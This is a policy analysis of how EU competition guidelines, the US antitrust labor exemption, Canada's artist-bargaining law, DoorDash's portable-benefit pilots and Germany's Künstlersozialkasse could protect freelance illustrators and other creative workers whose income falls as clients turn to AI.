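The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, went much further in 2022. Its *Guidelines on the application of Union competition law to collective agreements* cover the "solo self-employed", people without an employment contract who rely mainly on their own labor. They can own tools, so a musician with an instrument qualifies, and presumably so does an illustrator with a drawing tablet. Someone who rents out apartments or resells car parts does not qualify, because they are not mainly selling their own labor.

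The Commission treats some solo self-employed people as comparable to workers, so their collective agreements fall outside the ban. For others, it accepts that the ban may apply but promises not to take action. The table applies each condition to the example illustrator, assuming the illustrator and all the clients are in the EU.

| Situation | Commission's position | Does it fit the illustrator? |
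|---|---|---|
| At least half of income comes from one client, averaged over one or two years | Outside the ban | No, each client provided a twelfth last year and provides a sixth this year |
| Does the same work as a client's employees, side by side with them | Outside the ban | No, the illustrator works alone at home |
| Works through a digital platform that organizes the jobs | Outside the ban | No, clients commission directly |
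| Bargains with clients that represent a whole sector | No action | Yes, if for example all magazine publishers negotiate together |
| Bargains with clients that have over €2 million in turnover or assets, or at least 10 staff | No action | Yes, for larger clients |
| National law lets the trade bargain, for social reasons | No action | Depends on the country |
| Authors or performers bargain under national copyright rules | No action | Probably, where such rules exist |

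The size condition is the most useful one for a freelancer with many clients, because clients that negotiate together can combine their figures to meet it. The Commission gives the example of three car-repair firms with turnovers of €700,000, €1 million and €500,000. Each is too small alone, but their combined turnover of €2.2 million meets the condition. A small brewery that negotiated jointly with a magazine publisher would qualify in the same way. Agreements with clients below the threshold are not automatically illegal, but the Commission's promise would not cover the freelancers.

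The copyright condition matters most to people who write, draw or perform. Under the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive, authors and performers are entitled to "appropriate and proportionate" payment when they license their work, and countries may use collective bargaining to achieve this. The Commission gives the example of freelance journalists who jointly negotiate a 20 percent increase in what a publisher pays them, and says it would not intervene.

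The guidelines define a labor platform much as the Platform Work Directive does. The ban does not apply to creators' collective agreements with a site that organizes their work, but a site that only displays their profiles does not count as a labor platform. A streaming service that licenses their work is not obviously one either, but the size or copyright condition could cover it.

Under the half-of-income test, losing work to AI can perversely give a self-employed person a firmer right to bargain. Suppose a translator gets 40 percent of their income from one publisher and 30 percent from each of two agencies. If one agency switches to AI, the translator loses 30 percent of their income, and the publisher's share of what remains rises to 57 percent. Once this has lasted long enough to raise the average above half, the translator counts as economically dependent and comparable to a worker.

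The guidelines leave three gaps for commissioned work. First, the Commission's promise covers its own enforcement and does not bind the Court of Justice. Second, the guidelines protect only negotiations with clients and the preparations for them. They would not cover a group of illustrators that published a list of minimum fees without negotiating with anybody, as the British photographers' and musicians' associations did. Third, the guidelines do not require clients to bargain. In the car-repair example, the firms refuse to negotiate because they say an agreement would be illegal. Under the guidelines they could no longer give that reason, but they could still refuse because they do not want to pay more.

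### Agreements and AI clauses

It is less clear how much bargaining the exemptions have produced. The European Commission cites two agreements that cover both employees and self-employed people, a Dutch one for theater and dance and a Slovenian one for journalists. Both predate the guidelines, so they show that mixed agreements can work but not that the new policy led to any. The Commission's other example, of self-employed film and television translators who bargain under a national law, is hypothetical.

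The Commission will monitor how countries apply the guidelines and review them by 2030, according to EUbusiness. Translators and illustrators who are losing clients now could wait years for that review.

A recent British agreement between the performers' union Equity and TAC, an association of independent television producers in Wales, covers AI as well as minimum pay and conditions for programs commissioned for the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C. Nation.Cymru's *Welsh TV performers secure landmark AI protections in new industry agreement* reports that the deal is believed to be among the first UK collective agreements with specific protections against the misuse of AI. Members who voted backed it unanimously.

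The agreement is a limited precedent for illustrators. The Welsh producers already had an association and all make programs for the same broadcaster, which makes common terms much easier to reach. Protection against misuse can stop a producer from copying a performer's voice or face without permission, but it doesn't secure the performer another job.

### Canada's duty to bargain

For decades, Canada has gone further than the EU by requiring some clients to negotiate. Under its federal Status of the Artist Act, a labor board can certify an association to represent self-employed artists in a given field. Producers covered by the act must then bargain with the association in good faith over minimum terms. The artists remain independent contractors, so they can have many clients and keep their copyright.

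The federal act covers only federal institutions and broadcasters, so it would not apply to most of the illustrator's clients. Quebec's own law applies to private producers in fields such as film and theater, and the province later extended compulsory bargaining to literature and the visual arts. Such a law fits a magazine or book publisher more naturally than a brewery that buys one label a year.

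Canada's Supreme Court also ruled that two visual artists' associations could negotiate minimum fees for exhibiting existing works, rejecting the National Gallery of Canada's argument that the act did not cover such fees. In the United States, by contrast, selling a finished work may be what puts a freelancer outside the protection for collective bargaining.

### The US labor exemption

Congress passed the main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act, in 1890 to break up corporate monopolies, but employers soon used it against unions. Twelve of the first thirteen successful Sherman Act lawsuits were against unions. Congress responded with the Clayton Act of 1914, which declares that human labor "is not a commodity or article of commerce", and with the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932. Together, the two acts form the labor exemption, which lets workers organize and bargain over pay without breaking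 antitrust law.

Lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers independent contractors. On January 14, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, took the contractors' side. The agency announced in its *Federal Trade Commission Enforcement Policy Statement on Exemption of Protected Labor Activity* that it would not challenge contractors who provide labor and act together for better pay or conditions.

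The FTC relies on the wording of the 1932 act, under which a labor dispute can exist even if the two sides are not employer and employee. It also points out that in 1947 Congress excluded independent contractors from the National Labor Relations Act, which gives employees the right to bargain, but never added a similar exclusion to the antitrust exemption. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that the phrase "contracts of employment" in an exception to a 1925 arbitration law included independent contractors' agreements, because people in 1925 used the phrase for any agreement to perform work.

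The FTC's best support from a recent case comes from one in which 37 jockeys in Puerto Rico refused to race until they got higher pay and safer conditions. The horse owners sued them, alleging an illegal boycott, and in 2022 a federal appeals court ruled for the jockeys. It held that being independent contractors did not exclude them from the exemption, and that the key question was whether the dispute concerned pay for their labor. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, but the ruling binds federal courts only in Puerto Rico and four New England states.

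### The case against the FTC's reading

The FTC approved the statement by three votes to two. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, objected that the outgoing Biden administration should not announce enforcement plans days before President Trump took office. Neither dissenter disputed the majority's reading of the law.

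Alexander T. MacDonald argues in the Federalist Society's *Parting Shots* that the FTC's theory contradicts about a hundred years of case law. In his view, the 1932 wording protects employees who boycott a company other than their own employer and was never meant for true contractors. He cites three Supreme Court decisions that applied antitrust law to groups of independent fishermen, stitching contractors and trial lawyers.

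The FTC distinguishes two of these cases on the ground that neither dispute was mainly about pay for labor. The fishermen were selling fish, and the stitching contractors ran small businesses with machines, rent and profits. The trial lawyers' case is harder to distinguish, because these defense lawyers were selling little besides their own work when they refused new court appointments until the government raised their fees. The FTC's statement does not discuss their case. It says highly paid professionals with their own businesses would often fall outside the exemption, but that is too vague for a freelancer to know whether the exemption covers them.

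Other experts also see the law as unsettled. Hovenkamp argues in *Antitrust and the Labor Cartel* (2026) that the jockeys' ruling applies narrowly because the jockeys supplied only labor, while Uber drivers, for example, also supply cars. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Hafiz on an Institution-Focused Labor Exemption* (2026), Hiba Hafiz, a law professor at Boston College, proposes a new test based on the exemption's wording and policy because the ruling did not explain when a wage dispute becomes a price dispute.

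That distinction could decide the illustrator's case. Drawing a picture to a client's brief is labor, but the client receives a finished product and a license to use it. The FTC accepts that disputes over the sale of finished products are outside the exemption. It cites a 1945 appeals court decision about playwrights that rejected the exemption for a dispute over the price of "a finished product or certain rights therein". Illustrators who keep their copyright and sell licenses closely resemble those playwrights. Licensing a work gives freelancers in the EU an extra route to collective bargaining, but in the United States it may disqualify them from the exemption.

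### Whether the FTC statement still stands

MacDonald expected the new leadership to withdraw the statement quickly, but it does not appear to have done so. Digital Policy Alert's *Worker classification and protection regulation for independent contractors and gig workers* lists the statement as adopted, with no later event. This is weak evidence, because a tracker can miss a change. Even if the statement has not been formally withdrawn, the current commissioners may not agree with the policy.

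The statement offers freelancers little protection in any case, because it doesn't bind the FTC or anyone else. Clients can also bring their own antitrust lawsuits and, if they win, collect three times their losses. Suppose illustrators jointly raised the price of a drawing by $400 and a publisher bought 100 drawings. The overcharge would be $40,000, and the damages could reach $120,000 before legal fees. That risk might keep a small association from bargaining even if it had a good chance of winning in court.

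Supporters of the statement see this kind of threat as an abuse of antitrust law. In *Remarks on the Issuance of the Labor Exemption Policy Statement*, Bedoya (2025) describes truckers whom the law treats as business owners even though they have one truck and one boss. The International Center for Law & Economics disagrees, arguing in *Last-Minute Biden Labor-Antitrust Initiatives May ‘Have No Future’* that the policy could harm competition and consumers without really benefiting labor.

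The second half of that criticism is partly right. As MacDonald points out, even when contractors are exempt from antitrust law, federal labor law gives them no right to demand bargaining and no protection from retaliation. A magazine could refuse to meet an illustrators' association and then stop hiring its members.

### What a fee floor can do for commissioned work

A negotiated fee floor requires someone on the clients' side to agree to it. The Irish actors dealt with one association of advertising agencies, the Dutch musicians with one association for orchestras, and the Welsh performers with one for television producers. The illustrator's clients have no such association. Publishers could form one, but it would not include every brewery or dental practice that occasionally commissions an illustration.

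Even a collective agreement that sets a minimum fee per commission doesn't guarantee the number of commissions. To earn $48,000 again with only six clients, the illustrator would have to charge each $8,000, twice the old fee. Few clients who can get an AI image for almost nothing would accept that.

A floor is more useful against falling fees. Suppose the six remaining clients use the threat of AI to push the price of a drawing from $4,000 to $3,000. The illustrator's income would fall from $24,000 to $18,000. A floor of $4,000 would prevent that loss if all six clients stayed. If one left because of the floor, the illustrator would earn $20,000, still more than without it, but if two left, the illustrator would earn $16,000, which is less.

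The result would also differ between illustrators. Someone with loyal clients would gain, while a beginner who wins work by charging less might lose most of it. Siddiq and Zhang found that clients on Upwork have been moving towards cheaper freelancers in the trades most exposed to AI, which suggests that many clients care about price. But the finding does not show how many would switch to AI if human fees rose, and whether a floor helped illustrators as a group would depend on that number.

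### Bargaining over the use of AI

Supporters of collective bargaining can reply that freelancers may negotiate more than fees. An agreement could require a client to pay the full rate for redrawing an AI image, as the Hollywood writers' contract does for AI scripts. It could also stop clients from training AI on pictures they commissioned, or require a cancellation fee when a client drops a human artist halfway through a project.

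A charge on replacement, like the one in the actors' contract for commercials, would address the illustrator's loss most directly. Suppose publishers agreed to pay $1,000 into a fund whenever they used an AI picture instead of commissioning a drawing as they normally would. If all six of the illustrator's lost clients had signed and the fund passed the money on, the illustrator would recover $6,000, a quarter of the missing income. Unlike a higher fee floor, such a charge would not give clients another reason to switch to AI.

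EU competition law might limit what an agreement could include. The Commission's guidelines cover pay and the conditions under which a client may stop using a freelancer's services, so they would probably cover a minimum rate for redrawing AI images or a cancellation fee. They do not cover terms that go beyond working conditions or limit a company's freedom to hire the labor it needs. A promise to commission a fixed number of human drawings each year, or a charge on pictures that no freelancer worked on, might therefore fall outside them.

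Getting clients to accept these terms would be harder than drafting them. A magazine known for its illustrations might accept them to protect its reputation or keep artists it depends on. But a client that has already replaced its illustrators has little to gain from signing, and a Canadian-style duty to bargain would require it to negotiate in good faith but not to accept the terms.

Freelancers would also need a way to find out when a client broke the agreement. Under the Irish voice-over deal, actors were asked to consult the union before working below the agreed rate, so the union could learn about low offers from its members. But if a client quietly used AI instead of hiring an illustrator, there would be no illustrator on the job to report it. A replacement charge would therefore work only if clients disclosed the AI pictures they use and the association had the right to check their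 records.

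## DoorDash's portable-benefit pilots and the state laws around them

Clients can also support freelancers without negotiating with anyone, by paying into portable-benefit accounts that the freelancers own. The food-delivery company DoorDash tried such accounts with its couriers in Pennsylvania, Georgia and Maryland in 2024 and 2025, and the typical courier received between about $150 and $300. By July 2026, nine states had passed laws to encourage other companies to do the same. None of these laws requires clients to contribute, and the contributors known so far are delivery and ride-hailing apps.

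### The Pennsylvania pilot

DoorDash launched its first pilot in April 2024 with the support of Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. Couriers qualified if they made at least 100 deliveries from Pennsylvania businesses and earned at least $1,000 before tips between April and June, according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Portable Benefits for Gig-Workers*, a paper that supports portable benefits. They had until the end of July to open an account through Stride, a company that provides benefits for independent workers. DoorDash then deposited 4 percent of their pre-tip earnings. Couriers could add their own money, and the balance earned interest.

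DoorDash described the money as help with health insurance, retirement and time off, but the account worked much like an ordinary savings account. Couriers could spend the money with a debit card or transfer it to their own bank, and those who transferred it could say what it was for. In the first six months, they labeled 31.6 percent of the money as paid time off, 20.9 percent as emergency savings, 10.3 percent as health costs and 3.7 percent as retirement savings. A courier who chose "paid time off" may have spent the money on rent. Neither DoorDash nor Stride has data on debit card purchases.

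About 4,400 couriers joined, or 23 percent of those eligible, a low share for an offer of free money. In the small city of Altoona, 47 percent of the 104 eligible couriers enrolled, but in Philadelphia only 17 percent of 9,361 did. Some may have missed the invitation, and others may have thought the sums too small to justify opening an account.

After six months, the research firm NDP Analytics estimated that participants would receive nearly $400 on average over a full year. DoorDash eventually contributed more than $1.3 million, according to Palagashvili's *Bringing Portable Benefits to America's Independent Workforce* (2025). That is about $295 for each person who enrolled. The average probably fell short of the estimate because DoorDash extended the pilot from October 2024 to March 2025 only for couriers who were still active. The busiest couriers received more, with the top 10 percent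 getting over $580 and the top 1 percent over $1,000, according to DoorDash's *New Report Highlights the Impact of Portable Benefits Pilot Program in Pennsylvania* (2025).

### Georgia and Maryland

The two later pilots also paid 4 percent of pre-tip earnings. In Georgia, couriers qualified by earning at least $1,000 before tips in the first quarter of 2025, and the pilot ran through July, according to Progressive Grocer's *DoorDash Brings Portable Benefits Savings Pilot Program to Georgia*. DoorDash's *Flexible Benefits for Flexible Work* (2025) reports that about 5,500 joined. They built up an average of $163 each, including any money they added themselves, according to Bloomberg Government's *DoorDash-Backed Policy on Driver Benefits Spreads Across States* (2026).

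BW Research's *DoorDash Maryland Portable Benefits Pilot Program* (2026) is the most detailed report on any of the pilots. More than 20,000 Maryland couriers were eligible and more than 4,000 joined. Between July and October 2025, DoorDash paid over $800,000 into their accounts. Half the participants received $157 or less, while the top 1 percent received more than $700.

| | Pennsylvania | Georgia | Maryland |
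|---|---|---|---|
| Start | April 2024 | April 2025 | July 2025 |
| Participants | About 4,400 | About 5,500 | Over 4,000 |
| Amount per participant | About $295 on average | $163 on average | $157 for the median participant |
| Share of money labeled time off | 32% in the first six months | 31% | 35% of bank transfers |
| Share labeled emergency savings | 21% in the first six months | 34% | 25% of bank transfers |
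| Survey respondents who felt more secure | 77% | 73% | 74% |
| Evaluator | NDP Analytics | NDP Analytics | BW Research |

These sums buy very little insurance. The average unsubsidized health premium for a 40-year-old on the federal marketplace was nearly $500 a month in 2025, according to the Senate HELP Committee white paper, so $157 would cover about ten days. But a small payment can matter to someone with no savings. The Banner described a full-time driver in Prince George's County, Maryland, who could rarely afford a day off before the pilot began.

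### How much the surveys can prove

DoorDash commissioned the Pennsylvania survey from NDP Analytics, according to HR Brew's *Why tech companies and some lawmakers want to fund gig worker benefits*. NDP also wrote the Georgia report, which DoorDash calls independent. BW Research calls its Maryland evaluation independent but does not say who paid for it. DoorDash ran the Maryland survey, supplied the account data and gave input on the report.

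The satisfaction figures all come from people who had chosen to join. In Maryland, about 7 percent of participants (294 people) answered. BW Research describes no comparison group, and DoorDash's summaries of the Pennsylvania and Georgia results do not mention one. DoorDash could have randomly chosen which applicants got the money first, then compared their savings with those of applicants still waiting.

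The wording of the survey questions may also have affected the results a great deal. After six months, nearly 27 percent of surveyed participants in Pennsylvania said the pilot had improved their financial security, and 67 percent said it had made no difference. In the final results, 77 percent felt more secure. The contribution rate was still 4 percent, so something other than the rate probably caused most of the increase.

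The Maryland results suggest an explanation, because they show four possible answers, from "a lot more" to "a lot less" financially secure, and none for "no change". A quarter of respondents said the pilot made them feel less secure, which is surprising because it gave them money. Some of them probably meant that nothing had changed, and the same may be true of some of the 74 percent who said they felt more secure. If the final Pennsylvania survey used the same four answers, the missing option could account for much of the rise there too.

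The account records are better evidence that the pilots helped people save. The Maryland accounts took in $860,000, including couriers' own deposits and interest, and about $290,000 of that was still there in October. In Georgia, 61 percent of participants said they now had an interest-bearing savings account and hadn't had one before. DoorDash's contributions were automatic, and about a quarter of the Maryland participants who explained why they would recommend the program mentioned automatic saving.

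### State laws that protect contributing companies

Companies that give benefits to contractors risk helping them prove that they are really employees. The US Supreme Court has named employee benefits as a factor in a common test of employment status, as the Senate HELP Committee white paper explains. The paper argues that most companies therefore offer contractors no benefits, for fear of expensive lawsuits.

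Utah was the first state to reduce this risk. Under the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 233* (2023), contributions are voluntary and nobody may use them as a criterion for deciding whether a worker is an employee. Courts may not treat an app company's contribution as a sign of employment under the state's workers' compensation or unemployment insurance laws. Alabama and Tennessee passed similar laws in 2025. Georgia, Idaho, Kansas, Louisiana, West Virginia and Wyoming had done so by July 2026, according to Gibson's *Independent Contractor Misclassification and Compliance News July 2026* (2026).

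The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 987* (2026) lets "any person or entity" contribute, so a magazine or a brewery could pay into an illustrator's account. It also allows the contribution to come out of the contractor's pay, if the contractor agrees in writing and can opt out at any time. Louisiana's law has a similar provision, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 299 (HB 301)* (2026). A client that took a $160 contribution out of a $4,000 commission would pay the illustrator $3,840 in cash, and the contribution would add nothing to the client's costs.

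Some states have added tax relief, which can make a contribution worth more than an equal rise in fees. Idaho's law lets contractors exclude the whole contribution from taxable income and lets clients deduct it as a business expense, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Idaho Enacts Portable Benefit Plan Act, Offering Tax Breaks for Contractors* (2026).

Georgia's law lists unemployment insurance among the benefits that an account may pay for. Such insurance would suit the example illustrator much better than a savings account, but the law does not create it or require anyone to sell it. A private insurer would also face moral hazard.

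### Who has contributed so far

Shipt, a grocery-delivery service owned by Target, was the first company to contribute in Utah. It did not disclose how many workers would benefit, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *A Utah law, designed to help gig workers earn benefits* (2024). Stride lists Lyft, DoorDash and Shipt, all apps with large numbers of workers, as the companies in its portable-savings programs. There seem to be no published figures on contributions from publishers, advertising agencies or other clients that hire freelancers directly.

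Fear of lawsuits is probably not the only reason. DoorDash ran all three of its pilots in states that had no such law at the time; Georgia passed its law only after the pilot there had ended. A large company with its own lawyers and a governor's support can take more legal risk than a small magazine, but three years after Utah changed its law, there is little sign that smaller clients were holding back because they lacked legal protection.

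State laws cannot remove the whole risk, because they do not change federal law. In July 2025, Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the HELP Committee, introduced the Unlocking Benefits for Independent Workers Act, which would let companies offer contractors benefits without that counting as evidence of employment. The bill was part of a package that also included a single test of employment status for all federal laws and a bill on group health plans. Representative Kevin Kiley's Modern Worker Security Act would do much the same as Cassidy's benefits bill, according to Americans for Prosperity's *States Lead the Way on Portable Benefits and Flexible Work*. Bloomberg Government reported that federal versions of the policy were still pending in Congress in February 2026.

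### The argument over voluntary contributions

Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a leading supporter, argues that a modest legal change would help contractors without taking away the independence most of them want. In *Why Independent Workers — and the Companies That Hire Them — Need Portable Benefits*, a June 2026 opinion article in Governing, she and Jonathan Wolfson stress that these laws need no new government program and force nobody to take part. They argue that companies would contribute because doing so helps attract and keep workers. The Maryland survey gives this some support, since 74 percent of respondents said a permanent program would make them more likely to keep delivering for DoorDash.

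Critics doubt that companies will pay when they don't have to. Jeff Worthington, president of the Utah AFL-CIO, a union federation, pointed out that companies use contractors partly to avoid such costs. Laura Padin of the National Employment Law Project estimated that DoorDash contributes about $31 a month for most drivers, as Rainey reported in *Punching In* (2025). Padin argues that portable-benefit accounts are no substitute for insurance against sickness, disability or unemployment, and that many of these drivers should be employees.

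Wisconsin's governor, Tony Evers, vetoed a similar bill in 2025, objecting that it would lock drivers into contractor status without guaranteeing them any benefits. In an August filing, DoorDash (2025) reported $1.93 million in Wisconsin lobbying costs, which is more than it paid into couriers' accounts in Pennsylvania. It attributed 95 percent of its lobbying effort to a portable-benefits pilot and related bills.

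Supporters answer that most of these laws leave the tests for employment status alone. They are largely right, but the laws remove one piece of evidence that a misclassified worker could have used. The illustrator in the AB 5 example worked at one video-game studio four days a week. In Georgia, that studio could contribute to the illustrator's benefits account without weakening its claim that the illustrator was a contractor. The studio's control over the work would still count against that claim, so the change would matter mainly in close cases.

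Participants in the pilots wanted stronger protection than the laws provide. In Maryland, 96 percent said they would support a law requiring companies to contribute while workers remained contractors. Given three options, 59 percent chose contractor status with compulsory contributions, 27 percent chose contractor status alone and 14 percent chose employment. DoorDash cites these answers as support for portable benefits, but a voluntary law does not include the compulsory contributions that most respondents chose.

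Bills in Massachusetts and New Jersey would go further by requiring companies to pay into gig workers' accounts. In Massachusetts, Uber and Lyft already fund health insurance stipends for eligible drivers under a 2024 settlement with the state's attorney general. Uber has said it prefers an industry-wide rule, because drivers often work for several apps. Germany's social insurance fund for artists, which the next section describes, requires clients of creative freelancers to contribute.

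### Twelve clients and $160 each

If all twelve of the example illustrator's clients had paid 4 percent last year, the account would have received $160 from each, or $1,920 in total. This year only six clients remain, so the account would receive $960. The contribution is a share of earnings, so it falls by half when the illustrator's income does.

The $960 is 4 percent of the $24,000 loss. If the illustrator had also saved all of last year's contributions, the account would hold $2,880, or 12 percent of the loss. At $1,920 a year, saving the full $24,000 would take twelve and a half years, and only if the illustrator spent none of it in that time, even on health insurance.

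Even these figures assume that every client joins. A delivery app can set up one system for thousands of couriers, but a dental practice that buys one drawing would have to arrange a $160 payment. If only the two magazines among the twelve clients took part, the illustrator would get $320 a year. If the magazines were the first to switch to AI, the contributions would stop.

AI also gives clients less reason to contribute. Companies are most likely to offer benefits when they compete for workers. As clients replace illustrators with AI, more illustrators compete for each remaining commission, so clients don't need to offer anything extra. Clients who do want to help can already raise the fee by $160 without a special account. This carries little legal risk because an illustrator with twelve clients is very unlikely to count as anyone's employee.

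An account does have one advantage over insurance in that the illustrator can withdraw money without proving anything, whether a client left because of AI, a weak economy or a change of editor. Freelancers also have no reason to exaggerate their losses, since they would only be spending their own savings sooner.

The disadvantage is that individual savings, unlike insurance, do not move money from people who keep their income to people who lose it. Pooling small contributions works well when a few people lose work, but much less well when a whole trade does. Suppose 1,000 illustrators like this one shared a single fund, and 100 of them lost half their income. Contributions of 4 percent would raise about $1.82 million, enough to pay each of the 100 about $18,200, or 76 percent of the loss. If AI cost 500 of them half their income, the fund would raise $1.44 million and could pay each only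 $2,880, no more than the illustrator would have in a separate account after two years of saving.

### Paid leave for the self-employed

Some states run pooled insurance that freelancers can join. Self-employed people in Washington can opt into the state's paid family and medical leave program, which offers up to 12 weeks of paid time off. The state also has a pilot for ride-hailing drivers that runs from July 2024 to February 2029, according to the program's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Pilot*. Drivers report their earnings and pay premiums every quarter, and companies such as Uber and Lyft reimburse the premiums.

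The program converts earnings into hours so that people without a timesheet can qualify. It divides a driver's income by the state minimum wage, $16.66 an hour in 2025, and requires at least 820 hours, or about $13,700. Drivers can add hours from a regular job. The same formula would credit the example illustrator with about 1,440 hours this year, enough to qualify despite having lost half their income. An account funded by many clients could not offer such a steady benefit unless those clients kept buying.

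But the illustrator would also need a qualifying event. The program covers family and medical leave, so it might pay for time off for hand surgery, but it would not pay an illustrator who was able to work and could not find a client.

Illness and caregiving are easier to insure against than lost commissions. A doctor can confirm an operation and a birth certificate can confirm a new child, but nobody can easily confirm why a freelancer has no work. The number of people who fall ill is also fairly stable from year to year, so the state can set a premium that covers the claims. But AI could take work from most people in a trade within a year or two, as it seems to have done to some writers.

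Voluntary enrollment makes the problem worse, because people who expect to claim have the most reason to join. Washington limits this by starting a driver's coverage in the quarter after enrollment and paying benefits only after that quarter ends. Insurance for lost commissions would need a much longer wait, since illustrators can often foresee losing work to AI well before their last client leaves.

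Figures on how many self-employed people use state paid leave are hard to find. Coronel (2026), in *Many eligible workers aren't using paid family leave*, cites a survey of all California workers in which only 12 percent of those who had cared for a family member in the past four years had used paid family leave, though some of the others may not have needed time off. Use may well be lower among freelancers who have to enroll themselves, report their income and pay premiums, since most employees face fewer obstacles. The Center for American Progress (2026), in *Self-Employed Workers' Access to State Paid Leave*, praises the states that let self-employed people in but concludes that these programs need to be more accessible.

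## Germany's social insurance fund for artists

Germany makes clients contribute to freelancers' benefits, which none of the American portable-benefit laws do. Since 1983, a public fund called the Künstlersozialkasse has brought self-employed artists and writers into statutory health, long-term care and pension insurance. These artists and writers pay about half of the contributions, as employees do. A levy on businesses that buy creative work covers about 30 percent, and the federal government covers the other 20 percent. The fund does not pay artists who run out of commissions. A client who replaces an artist with AI probably owes no levy on the AI's output.

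### Who belongs to the fund

Insurance is compulsory for everyone who qualifies. According to the Künstlersozialkasse's *Künstlersozialversicherung*, members must work independently as artists or writers, do so for a living rather than as a hobby, and employ no more than one person, not counting trainees and people in very small jobs. They must also earn more than €3,900 a year from this work, although newcomers are exempt from that minimum for three years. The number of clients doesn't matter, so the example illustrator would qualify.

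The fund had 185,932 members at the end of 2025, according to *Berechnung des Künstlersozialabgabesatzes 2027* (2026), the calculation behind the 2027 levy rate. Their pension contributions imply an average income of about €19,400. Tempel, who runs the fund, told a parliamentary committee that Germany had about 1.82 million self-employed people without staff in 2022, and that just under a third of them worked in cultural and creative occupations (*Stellungnahme der Künstlersozialkasse*, 2026). The fund therefore reaches roughly three in ten of those creative workers. Tempel added that many creative workers combine several occupations, which can exclude them from the fund.

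### A €4,000 commission, step by step

Suppose the example illustrator lives in Germany and has no children and no business expenses. A magazine pays €4,000 for a drawing in 2026. The *Künstlersozialabgabe-Verordnung 2026* (Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales, 2025) sets this year's levy rate at 4.9 percent, so the magazine owes the fund €196 on top of the fee.

The magazine has to register with the fund without waiting for a bill. The Illustratoren Organisation (2024), a German illustrators' association, reminds clients that freelancers have no duty to tell them about the levy. By March 31 of the following year, the magazine reports the total it paid to self-employed artists and writers. The Künstlersozialkasse's reporting form, *Meldebogen 2025*, requires a return even if the total is zero. According to *The Künstlersozialkasse in 2027* (Clemens, 2026), businesses that only occasionally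 commission creative work owe nothing if they pay less than €1,000 a year for it. A brewery that commissioned a single €4,000 drawing would be over the limit.

The illustrator's side of the calculation uses the rates in the Künstlersozialkasse's *Aktuelle Werte in der Sozialversicherung für 2026*, including the average surcharge that health insurers add.

| Insurance on €4,000 of income | Illustrator pays | Fund pays |
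|---|---|---|
| Pension | €372 | €372 |
| Health | €350 | €350 |
| Long-term care | €96 | €72 |
| Total | €818 | €794 |

The illustrator gets €794 towards insurance, four times what the magazine paid in. Part of the difference comes from the federal subsidy, and the rest comes from levies on other fees. The Künstlersozialkasse points out that clients owe the levy whether or not the artist is insured. They also owe it on the whole fee, including any part the artist spends on materials. The fees subject to the levy total more than €7 billion a year, about twice what the fund's members earn.

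### Compliance and the cost to clients

The national pension insurer audits clients and can collect unpaid levies for past years, according to *Die Künstlersozialabgabe*, a leaflet from the Hannover chamber of commerce (IHK Hannover). An illustrator with twelve clients therefore doesn't have to pursue any of them for the levy, and keeps the insurance even if a client never pays.

There seem to be no published figures comparing how many clients paid before and after the government tightened audits. The levy rate is only indirect evidence of compliance. It fell from 4.8 percent in 2017 (Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales, 2016) to 4.2 percent by 2022. Better compliance could have contributed by spreading the same cost over more fees, but so could rising fees or extra federal money.

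The rate then rose to 5 percent in 2023, according to the sports-club advice service VIBSS, and stayed there until this year's small cut. The labor ministry's June draft, *Künstlersozialabgabe-Verordnung 2027* (Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales, 2026), would return it to 5 percent in 2027.

The fund can charge clients 5 percent in 2027 only by using up a surplus of €64 million. It expects to need €429.5 million from them that year, which is 5.9 percent of the €7.28 billion it expects them to spend on fees. Unless there is a new surplus, the rate will probably have to rise again in 2028.

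Clients have objected to the levy since its early years. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld it in 1987, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2025), the German parliament's research service, examined whether later developments call for a new assessment. Business groups now mostly want to limit the rate. The music publishers' association DMV argues in *Künstlersozialkasse* (2024) that the levy weighs on small companies and should never exceed 5 percent. VUT, which represents independent music companies, calls in *Stabilisierung Abgabesatz Künstlersozialkasse* (2024) for raising the federal share from 20 back to 25 percent. On the fund's 2027 figures, that would cost taxpayers about €70 million and lower the rate from 5.9 to 4.9 percent without drawing on the surplus.

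Other critics think the fund excludes too many people. It accepts writers, performers, musicians, visual artists and those who teach these subjects, but not everyone who works in culture. BKJ's *Weitere Verbesserung der Künstlersozialversicherung* (2024) calls for admitting people in non-artistic cultural jobs, such as those who introduce audiences to art. In borderline cases between art and craft, the fund favors established applicants because it looks at whether experts in the field treat them as artists, for example through exhibitions or membership of a professional association.

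### When an artist's income halves

The fund insures its members against illness, the need for care, disability and old age. Sick pay normally starts in the seventh week of an illness. Unlike the income-support schemes in a later section, the fund pays nothing to a healthy artist who has no commissions, but it lowers contributions when a member's income falls.

Members estimate next year's income each winter and pay monthly contributions on the estimate. If clients leave in the spring, the illustrator can lower the estimate, and the new contributions apply from the first of the next month. The table uses the 2026 rates and shows what happens at twelve, six and one commissions a year.

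| | Twelve commissions | Six commissions | One commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €48,000 | €24,000 | €4,000 |
| Illustrator's contributions | €9,816 | €4,908 | €1,254 |
| As a share of income | 20% | 20% | 31% |
| Fund's contributions | €9,528 | €4,764 | €1,207 |
| Total paid towards the pension | €8,928 | €4,464 | €744 |

If the illustrator's income halves, they keep full medical cover and pay €4,908 less for insurance. The lower payments help with the monthly bills, but the fund replaces none of the missing €24,000. The fund's support also halves, as DoorDash's contributions would, and the illustrator builds up only about half as much pension that year. Tempel acknowledged that the fund cannot solve this problem, because low incomes inevitably produce low pensions.

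Many artists already have very low pensions. BBK's *Stellungnahme zur Künstlersozialabgabe-Verordnung 2027* (2026), a statement from the German visual artists' association, cites a survey in which nine in ten visual artists earned less than €20,000 a year from their art. More than half of those drawing a pension received less than €800 a month.

Members risk falling below the €3,900 entry threshold only after a much larger loss. An illustrator with one €4,000 commission left is still above it, but the fund counts income after expenses, so €100 of expenses would erase the margin. Members may fall short twice in six years without losing their cover. A third bad year can end it, when paying for health insurance on their own would be hardest.

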